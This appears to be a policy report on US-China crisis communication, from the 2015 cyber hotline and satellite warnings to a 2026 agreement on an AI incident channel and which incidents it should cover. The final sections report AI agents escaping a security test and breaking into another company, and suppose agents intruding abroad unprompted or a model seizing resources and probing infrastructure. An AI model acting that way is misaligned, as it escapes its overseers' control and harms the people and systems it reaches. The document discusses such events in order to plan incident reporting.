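An earlier US-China cyber working group, created around the time of a presidential summit in June 2013, lasted less than a year. China suspended it after the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers in May 2014 with stealing American companies' trade secrets, according to the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* A senior US security official said in the South China Morning Post's *US-China cybercrime cooperation stalls after military official hacking charges* that cooperation between the two countries' police also stopped, while the hacking did not decline.

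China resumed talks under the threat of sanctions. In the summer of 2015, press reports suggested that President Barack Obama's administration was ready to impose sanctions over the thefts. Sanctions would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate (Segal 2022, *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*). The two presidents announced an agreement on 25 September.

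Under the terms in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised to give timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to investigate any that came from their own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well the two sides were answering requests. The ban on theft did not cover spying for national security, which American officials regard as something all states do.

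The hotline in this agreement was mainly a way to complain about slow replies to requests made through ordinary channels. Its stated purpose was "the escalation of issues that may arise" when one side responded to the other's requests. For example, if the FBI traced an attack on an American bank to a server in Shenzhen, it would first send the Chinese police an ordinary request to preserve the server's records. If no useful answer came, a senior official could then raise the matter on the hotline.

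### Fourteen months to set up a line

The ministers first met in December 2015. They agreed what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should respond, but left the hotline's scope and procedures for later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Officials rehearsed some scenarios together in April 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) records that in June the ministers approved a work plan for the hotline and decided to test it before September. They welcomed its launch in December, more than fourteen months after the presidents had announced it. Because both governments wanted the line and were on fairly good terms, this timeline is a useful benchmark for how soon after a summit to expect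 a new channel to work.

It is unclear whether anyone ever used the line for a real incident. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), the joint summary of the December meeting, says the two sides would "continue to use the hotline" and review its use routinely. The word "continue" implies that the line had already been used, though perhaps only for test calls. The published summaries describe no call about an actual attack, and no participant seems to have described one publicly, though a successful call might have been kept secret.

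The Trump administration kept the hotline at first. In October 2017, ministers at the renamed dialogue agreed to "make full use" of it for urgent problems arising from significant cyber incidents (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, 2017). This went further than the 2015 text because an official could now call about the incident itself. The ministers hoped to meet again in 2018, but there is no sign that they did.

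By then the agreement behind the hotline was failing. In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking its promise on commercial theft, which helped justify new tariffs. Yet that July, Mitchell (2018) reported in *'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that the United States had not publicly used any of the agreement's own tools to raise a breach. In November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said he thought China was violating the deal, though he also said attacks had dropped a great deal. The Justice Department charged two more alleged Chinese government hackers in December.

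Neither government appears to have formally closed the hotline. But in February 2022 Segal advised Congress's US-China commission that the two countries should identify "points of contact for communication during a cyber crisis", so he probably did not think anyone would answer the hotline.

The cyber agreement may have reduced Chinese hacking while it lasted. The security company FireEye counted about sixty network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, but most of that fall seems to have come before the agreement. Segal suggests that China may have been moving its spying from the PLA to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security, in which case part of the fall was due to better concealment. Alternatively, he thinks China may really have cut back, then lost interest in the deal when the trade war began.

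### Police cases and military hackers

Cooperation on ordinary crime was easier. *Prospects for U.S.-China Cybercrime Cooperation* (Cheng, 2017) describes two cases in which the countries' police forces helped each other. In one, the FBI worked with China's Ministry of Public Security against websites that broke into email accounts for a fee, and the Chinese arrested an operator who had compromised 300 accounts. In the other, a tip from the Chinese ministry led to a man in Flushing, New York, who ran 18 Chinese-language websites, some offering child pornography. He was sentenced to 210 months in prison. Cheng prosecuted the first case, so he is well informed about it but may be inclined to see it as a success.

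Even in these cases the procedure was slow. The two countries have a legal assistance agreement, but Cheng considers it poorly suited to cybercrime, because investigators need to preserve and trace data before it disappears. Direct contact between police officers is quicker but depends on relationships that take years to form.

American officials had little direct contact with the Chinese military's hackers. Segal notes that the PLA officers at earlier cyber talks came from the PLA's foreign affairs office and did not conduct cyber operations. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed PLA officials on when the United States would use cyber weapons, and the PLA offered nothing in return. The 2015 agreement set up a separate group of senior experts to discuss rules of state behaviour, but the group met once, in May 2016. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity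 Relations*, the American military still wanted more contact on cyber matters after the 2017 dialogue, but the Chinese side preferred to rely on the existing meetings and was still angry about the indictments.

### The Geneva meeting on Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the name security researchers gave to a Chinese hacking campaign against American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. The hackers stayed in part of the US electric grid for 300 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. American officials believe the aim was to be ready to cause damage in a future war, which made the campaign different from the commercial theft Obama and Xi had discussed. It also went against a promise both sides made at the last meeting of 2016 to help each other promptly with cyber incidents affecting critical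 infrastructure.

The two governments discussed Volt Typhoon face to face in Geneva in December 2024, after American officials had spent much of that year warning the public about it. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) revealed the meeting the following April, citing unnamed current and former American officials. The meeting lasted half a day. Nate Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, led an American delegation that included people from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The senior Chinese official was Wang Lei, who coordinates cyber policy at the Foreign Ministry.

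At the meeting, the Americans warned that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to plant hackers in civilian infrastructure, or how readily the United States would regard this as an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubt that Xi and other Chinese leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. This was a sensible use of the meeting, since the Hainan collision had shown how poorly information can be passed along within the Chinese government.

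According to the American account, Wang replied by linking the intrusions to US military support for Taiwan. He did not say that China was responsible, but most of the Americans in the room took his remarks as a tacit admission and a threat. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne who was not at the meeting, thought an official would say such a thing only on instructions from the top leadership.

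The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the report "complete disinformation". Wang had given his version of China's exchanges with the Biden administration on infrastructure hacking three months before the Journal's story, in the ministry's *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Takes an Interview* (2025). He said China had rejected accusations made without evidence, complained about American attacks on Chinese telecommunications, finance and transport systems, and explained which infrastructure Chinese law classes as critical.

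The two accounts are closer than they look, because one government can naturally hear a deniable hint as an admission while the other maintains that it made none. The American reading is plausible, but it rests on one delegation's impressions, and an official who says that support for Taiwan has consequences could be stating a general policy. If Wang did mean it as a threat, he conveyed a message about intentions but left the facts unsettled. Neither account mentions an agreement to remove the hackers or a number to call if an American water plant failed.

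### Collision warnings in orbit

Satellite operators call a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit a conjunction. Each government can track both objects with its own radars and telescopes and calculate roughly how near they will come. Only the operator knows whether its satellite is about to change course, so a warning is most useful when it includes the operator's plans. If both operators move their satellites without telling each other, they may put them on a new collision course.

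In November 2015 the Financial Times reported that the United States and China had set up a direct link for warnings of possible satellite collisions. Until then, the American military's trackers had sent these warnings through diplomats to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which had to pass them on to the satellite's operator. The direct link saves time, which matters because the trackers may become sure of a close approach only a day or two before it happens.

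The link did not prevent a dispute in 2021. That December, China complained to the United Nations that its new space station had twice manoeuvred to avoid satellites from Starlink, the internet network run by the American company SpaceX. The United States replied with a formal note early in 2022, as The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* recounts. In that note, American officials said neither approach had met their threshold for an emergency warning. The two governments had no common rule for how close was too close. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its experts had emailed the American side several times and got no reply, while the United States said it knew of no attempt at contact before the complaint.

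For years, NASA warned China about possible collisions between their spacecraft but seldom got a reply. Its notes would say, "You hold still, we'll maneuver around you", according to Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, in *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. On 1 October 2025, China's space agency contacted NASA first about a possible collision, recommended that the American satellite stay on course, and said it would move its own. Drew told a conference in Sydney the next day that this had never happened before and that NASA had held "a bit of a celebration".

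The message is a good model for a notification. It gave the prediction, the action the sender would take and the one action the recipient needed to avoid. NASA could check the prediction against its own data, and neither agency had to explain how the two satellites came to be on converging paths. The exchange took place even though American law has restricted NASA's direct dealings with China since 2011.

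Why China changed is less certain. According to *China makes call on space safety* (2025), people at the Sydney conference reported that Chinese companies had also begun contacting SpaceX and another Western operator, OneWeb, about close approaches. The Space Review suggested that China might simply have more to lose, since it was launching its own large satellite networks. I think that explanation is more likely, because the American warnings had been arriving for years and what had changed was the number of Chinese satellites.

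### A near miss on social media

In December 2025, a Chinese rocket from Jiuquan released nine satellites, one of which passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice-president, complained on X that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the deployment with operators already in orbit. He said the danger arises when operators do not share their ephemeris, the file listing where a satellite will be and when.

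CAS Space, which launched the rocket, did not accept blame. It said the approach, if confirmed, happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, after its own work had ended. But it agreed that operators should cooperate more, according to Newswav's *Starlink satellites almost smash into Chinese ones, SpaceX says*. The company may be right about its role, because by then the satellite's owner was in the best position to know the satellite's path. A link between NASA and the Chinese space agency does not automatically reach that owner.

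The incident was fairly small, and the satellites missed each other. But it shows how quickly a shared technical problem becomes an argument about fault when the first message is a public complaint. The two companies could have settled the facts privately if each had known whom to email at the other.

### The ZTE ban of 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, depended on American chips and software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions. On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it for seven years, after finding that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible. By 9 May ZTE had stopped its main operations.

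Xi raised the matter directly with Trump. The presidents spoke by phone on 8 May, and on 13 May Trump announced on Twitter that they were working together to get ZTE back into business. He later said Xi had asked him to look into it. In June the Commerce Department reached a settlement that required ZTE to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-appointed compliance monitors. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, 88 days after imposing it.

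Lower officials had little freedom to compromise because the ban was a legal penalty that the Commerce Department had good grounds to defend, but a direct appeal to the president worked. Members of both parties objected that Trump was trading away law enforcement, and the Senate voted in June to restore the ban, though Congress later dropped the measure. Trump had also openly tied the case to the wider trade talks and to his personal relationship with Xi, which encourages each side to use the next company as leverage.

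### Rare earths and the road to Busan

The October 2025 dispute moved faster and threatened much more trade. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply.

- 29 September: the US Commerce Department extends its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists.
- 9 October: China announces much wider controls on rare earths, including some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material.
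- 10 October: Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and says there seems to be no reason to meet Xi.
- 12 October: Trump posts that "it will all be fine".
- 18 October, Beijing time: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talk by video.
- 25 and 26 October: negotiators meet in Kuala Lumpur and agree the outline of a deal.
- 30 October: Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea. China suspends its October controls for a year, the United States suspends its ownership rule for the same period, and the tariff threat is dropped.

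The dispute over the first two days is the most instructive part for anyone designing a channel. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Fox News that the Americans learned of the Chinese controls from public sources, immediately asked for a call, and were put off. China's commerce ministry said it had given notice beforehand through an existing dialogue on export controls. Both accounts could be true if the notice was vague or went to an office that did not recognize its importance. Either way, the officials in Washington who had to decide how to react were not prepared by the notice. Requiring an acknowledgement would at least have shown where the notice stopped.

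The presidents had also rescued a deal earlier that year. The two governments agreed to a tariff truce in May, then accused each other of breaking it. On 3 June the Chinese Foreign Ministry complained about American guidance on AI chips and a halt to sales of chip-design software, according to China Daily's *China rejects US claims of violating consensus in Geneva talks* (2025). Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London the following week.

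According to CSIS's *Don't Blink*, Trump wants to deal with Xi directly, while Xi prefers envoys to settle matters before the leaders meet. The October dispute followed Xi's preferred sequence, with a video call and then a negotiating round before the Busan meeting. That meeting came 21 days after the rare earth announcement, which was quick for a trade negotiation. Xi was willing to skip the envoys when ZTE, a large Chinese company, was about to fail.

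### Why satellites were easier than hackers

These cases suggest that notification may work best when both sides hold the same physical data and neither has to admit fault, and worst when the event is espionage that one side denies. The NASA exchange and Volt Typhoon fit this reading well. NASA could verify the Chinese warning without trusting the sender. American officials in Geneva had evidence of intrusions, but China would not accept it, and admitting responsibility would have meant admitting that it was preparing for sabotage.

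The other cases suggest that cooperation depends more on who is at fault than on what data each side has. In the two police investigations, the forces began with different evidence and shared it because the suspects were private criminals whom both governments wanted to catch. In the space station dispute, both governments could track the objects but still ended up complaining to the United Nations, because China blamed an American company and the United States denied that there had been any danger.

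Shared data were not enough to get a reply, either. The physics of a close approach in orbit was the same in 2015 as in 2025, yet China mostly ignored NASA's notes until it had more satellites of its own at risk. This suggests that the recipient must also expect some benefit from replying. In the cyber case, Chinese officials had little reason by 2018 to think that a helpful answer would spare them tariffs or indictments.

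The trade disputes hardly test the reading, because the governments had published the measures themselves and nobody had to work out who had banned sales to ZTE or restricted rare earths. They argued over terms, and each president could suspend his own government's order. I would therefore be careful about treating Busan as a precedent for technical emergencies. Three weeks was fast enough there because most of the Chinese controls had not yet taken effect and the tariff had a start date. A president cannot suspend a software fault by signing an order, and a satellite collision expected within a day leaves no time to arrange a summit.

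## What the two governments agreed on AI incidents

The White House announced the agreement on a channel for AI incidents late on 25 September 2026, eleven years to the day after Obama and Xi announced their cyber agreement. China published its own version the next day. Each government's account described the channel in one sentence, and neither explained what counts as an incident, which office would answer or how quickly. By early December there was no clear public sign that the channel was working.

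### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after agreeing that such talks were needed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

The United States sent a team of technical experts to the talks, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw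 the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

Accounts of the agenda differ too. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, describes a broader agenda that included AI's risks and global governance. Sun's account fits better with the fact that China involved civilian agencies.

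On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The understanding does not oblige either government to tell the other if an AI system goes wrong.

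The Geneva talks and the State Department post that had helped run them both ended with the change of president in Washington. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a person who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalls that the team took a more laissez-faire view and did not seem particularly interested.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic released details of Mythos, a model that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. The model alarmed officials in both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel, and a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line for AI like those it already had in other fields.

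The two governments then described the summit's results differently. Bessent said on 14 May that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said he did not think the two countries would be having the discussion if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into the protocol and then take them to the rest of the world.

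The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account was shorter. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol, and neither man's account of the results included the emergency channel that American officials had raised beforehand. The Americans apparently still had to persuade Beijing to set one up.

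### The New York talks

The first session took four months to arrange. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side at a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem but might settle some basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

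The teams met in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs trade relations with Washington, led the Chinese delegation. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that count as national security threats. Berkowitz (2026) also reported, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Bessent concentrated on the channel during that weekend's meetings.

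Chinese accounts of the session give little detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that AI had come up during the consultations. On 24 September, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and would also use it for follow-up work from the round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This was the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, but the two governments had already held one in Geneva.

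The commerce ministry's description groups AI with tariffs and investment, which could make an alert depend on the state of the trade talks. But four days later Guo, at the Foreign Ministry, spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels" and did not mention trade. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry led the AI talks for China, and the National Security Council and the State Department led them for the United States. By September 2026 trade and finance officials had taken over on both sides, and public statements do not make clear whether they would also run an incident line.

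### The two September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. As he was leaving, analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They could rely only on American officials' earlier announcement of a planned incident line. That night the White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua then published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

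ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI from both. They run to three sentences each and match almost clause for clause, so the two governments probably negotiated the wording together. The differences are small:

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
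| What it covers | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

According to both texts, the governments agreed to establish the channel, so it still has to be set up. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, so the New York session seems to count as the first.

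The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, and outlets including CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), repeated this. The Chinese text does not support the claim, since it uses "AI" throughout, as Guo did two days later. Xi and Trump met again in November, and in the Chinese account Xi referred to AI while Trump referred to super intelligence. Xi may have agreed in conversation that Trump could use the term, but Chinese officials have not adopted it in their published statements.

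Using both "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI) could cause trouble later because people define the second term differently. Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, while many researchers use it only for a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not an "SI incident." The simplest fix would be to state in the channel's procedures that the two terms mean the same thing.

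China's list also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item appears in a closing paragraph, apart from the sentence on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also treats the military memorandum and the AI channel as separate. This suggests that the governments did not see the AI channel as a military line, though neither text rules that out.

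### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

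The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the speech, said Bessent stated that Washington and Beijing "are establishing" the channel. Either way, he was describing a channel that was still being set up six and a half weeks after the summit.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

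The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides stand by it, this agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

There are two reasons for caution about the military pledge. First, Xinhua's readout of the meeting does not mention one, and the closest it comes is Xi's general remark about human control. Second, Bessent described the scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" military actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target on a patrol would violate the first version but might not violate the second.

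The understanding covers how each country uses AI and does not require either to tell the other when something fails. It might still help an official during a crisis call. If an American or Chinese system opened fire without an order, the caller could describe the event as a fault and point to a principle that both presidents had reportedly accepted. The listener would have some reason to take that seriously, because no government would want to admit to breaking the pledge on purpose.

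### Did the November exchange happen, and is the channel running?

There is no clear evidence that a separate session of the AI dialogue took place in November. On the 17th, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session.

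The governments could reasonably say that the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange, since both September texts use the broad term "exchange" and neither specifies a meeting of experts. Bessent had also said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may have met there privately as well, since Bessent travelled with the president. But if the purpose was to compare testing methods or write procedures for the channel, a conversation between two presidents about the whole relationship would not have achieved much.

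The channel is probably still under negotiation. Nobody has publicly named an office at either end, announced a test or described a message sent over it. A secret trial is possible, and the governments might have good reason not to announce one.

Ten weeks is also short compared with the fourteen months the cyber hotline took to open. At that pace, the AI channel would open in late November 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. They already have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce at that meeting, which may leave little time for the details of an incident line.

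### What the texts leave open

Stan noted that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of notification each side would give. Other terms are also undecided. The older military arrangements provide a starting point for most of the undecided terms, though not always a good one.

| Undecided term | Public indications so far | Nearest existing rule |
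|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents (Bessent); national security threats (US proposal in New York) | The Defense Telephone Link annex covers crises but does not define them |
| Operator | Trade and finance officials led the talks; no office named for the channel | The 2014 military memorandum names one defence office on each side |
| Deadline | Prompt warning, with no number of hours | 24 hours for a written answer to a call request |
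| Duty to reply | None in the September texts | A written refusal is enough |
| Confidentiality | None in the September texts | No sharing of military notifications with third parties without written approval |
| Military systems | Separate military memorandum planned; reported pledge on human involvement | The defence ministries have their own line |

The duty to reply depends on whether the channel is only for alerts or also for questions, which the governments have not explained. American officials have mostly described a way for the government with the problem to alert the other, and an alert can be useful even if nobody answers it. Both texts use the phrase "communication channel", which could also cover a government asking about something it has noticed, and it would then need a reply.

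EconoTimes reported Bessent as saying that each side should be able to warn promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. On that description, if software agents started moving money out of American banks and investigators traced them to a Chinese company's model, the first message would have to come from China. Beijing might not know about the incident yet, or might not want to disclose it, and an alert system would give Washington no agreed right to ask.

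The September texts do not specify whether a criminal's use of a Chinese model against an American target is an AI incident, an ordinary cybercrime or both. Such a case is plausible, since Bessent said in the interview in which he praised the military understanding that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. He offered this as an argument for keeping America's technological lead, and did not suggest raising the attacks through the new channel.

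Military incidents could also fall under more than one line. If an uncrewed American naval vessel lost contact with its operators and headed for the Chinese coast, the defence ministries' line would be the obvious one to use. But officials might first learn of the fault from the company that supplied the navigation software, which might be dealing with a civilian department. Unless the two governments decide in advance which line takes priority, the two lines could carry slightly inconsistent messages about the same event.

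### Who wants the channel, and for what

The Trump administration supports a narrow form of dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

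Trump's position has shifted. Before the summit he called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China catch up, according to ChinaTechNews. In September he agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. About a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. By November, according to China, he was asking for more cooperation. These positions can be consistent if he sees the channel as a precaution that does not slow American companies.

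When a reporter asked Guo on 28 September whether the US-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could guard together against the misuse or malicious use of AI. That wording covers criminals and terrorists but not accidents. His Shenzhen remark about keeping AI under human control came closer to covering a system that its own operators cannot stop.

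This disagreement need not delay the channel, because two governments can warn each other of accidents without agreeing on the role of the United Nations. But it could make the definitions harder to write. Kratsios' supporters may object to a shared list of events that each side must report, because such a list is a small international rule. They would accept voluntary notification more readily, but governments could also ignore it more easily.

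Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a more explicit emergency line on 7 October, less than two weeks after the summit. She wants a secure channel modelled on the Moscow hotline, for use when an AI malfunction, a loss of control or another serious incident threatens either country's security (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026)). The proposal is not legislation. The same framework would also have AI developers report serious failures and submit to independent audits, which would be a useful addition to the September agreement because a government can only warn the other about problems it has been told about.

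Outside experts have mostly welcomed the idea of a channel but expect little from it at first. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said that the outcomes would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in the same report that both governments had a motive to manage a cross-border crisis well, and that China worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. In July, former American officials argued that safety talks would serve US interests by giving Washington a view of China's advances and weaknesses in AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument to make to Congress, but making it publicly is unwise because Chinese officials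 may share less if they think the United States is collecting intelligence.

On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) calls sustained dialogue a strategic necessity. She thinks it could build technical confidence and keep competition over AI from setting off a crisis, though she does not expect it to end the rivalry.

The main reason to doubt that anyone will use the channel is the record of the military lines and the cyber hotline. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue in their title that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The governments could start practicing now, without waiting for a finished agreement, as their officials did when they rehearsed cyber scenarios together eight months before the cyber hotline opened.

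## Deciding which AI incidents to report

The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without defining what counts as an incident, so officials still have to write a trigger, the condition that obliges or permits one side to notify the other. They can borrow from agreements on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The international health rules have the most detailed test, but it works poorly for two events from 2026. The escape of AI agents from an OpenAI security test, after which they broke into another company, barely meets the test. The discovery of two software flaws clearly meets it, even though describing them to a rival before a fix was ready would have been dangerous. A short list of events that each side must report, with other reports optional, would probably work better.

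### What could concern the other government

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software. If an American company's agent broke into computers in China without being told to, Chinese investigators would see a skilled intrusion from the United States and probably suspect the American government. The company might be the only party able to stop the agent. A notice would give China an explanation other than espionage and someone to ask for help.

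Criminals using a capable model can create the same suspicion. Suppose a gang attacks a Chinese port from rented servers in Virginia, at a scale that once required a government's resources. Washington would want to tell Beijing that the attackers were criminals and that the FBI was after them. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose that the channel cover this kind of misuse, along with malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. They would leave out clearly hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state. That is sensible in principle, but nobody may know who is responsible in the first hours, so the trigger for reporting should depend on what has happened rather than on who did it.

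Accidents with autonomous weapons and vehicles are easier to recognise. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell Chinese commanders quickly that whatever the system did next was unintended, because they may have to decide whether to shoot.

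The theft or leak of a dangerous model matters to both countries because a thief can copy the files and run them anywhere. It may also be the incident that governments are least willing to report. Lim and Kok reported that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training models on the output of American ones, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. Training on a model's output is different from stealing its files, but American officials who already suspect Chinese companies will hesitate to tell Beijing that a model has been stolen or leaked. They would be more willing if they were confident that the thief was an ordinary criminal.

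Advanced models can also find flaws in software that both countries depend on. The model may have worked as its owner intended, and the danger is that other people could exploit the flaws it found.

A fault in AI used near nuclear command is the least likely of these incidents but would be the worst. An analysis tool might wrongly report an attack, or give leaders bad advice during a real crisis. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* recommends that governments test AI systems for a bias towards escalation before using them to support nuclear or crisis decisions. Testing would reduce the risk, but a fault could still put one side's forces on alert, and the other side might see this happen. The other side would need an explanation within minutes, from officials with strong reasons not to discuss their warning systems.

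Some incidents may start in neither country. Ruhl also imagines China being the first to discover that a model in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Calling Washington should be easier because neither government would be at fault, but a reporting rule limited to each side's own models would not cover the incident.

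### Three ways to write a trigger

The United States and the Soviet Union based their rule for reporting incidents on the danger of a misunderstanding. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each country to immediately report any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also immediately report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems, if the event could lead to war.

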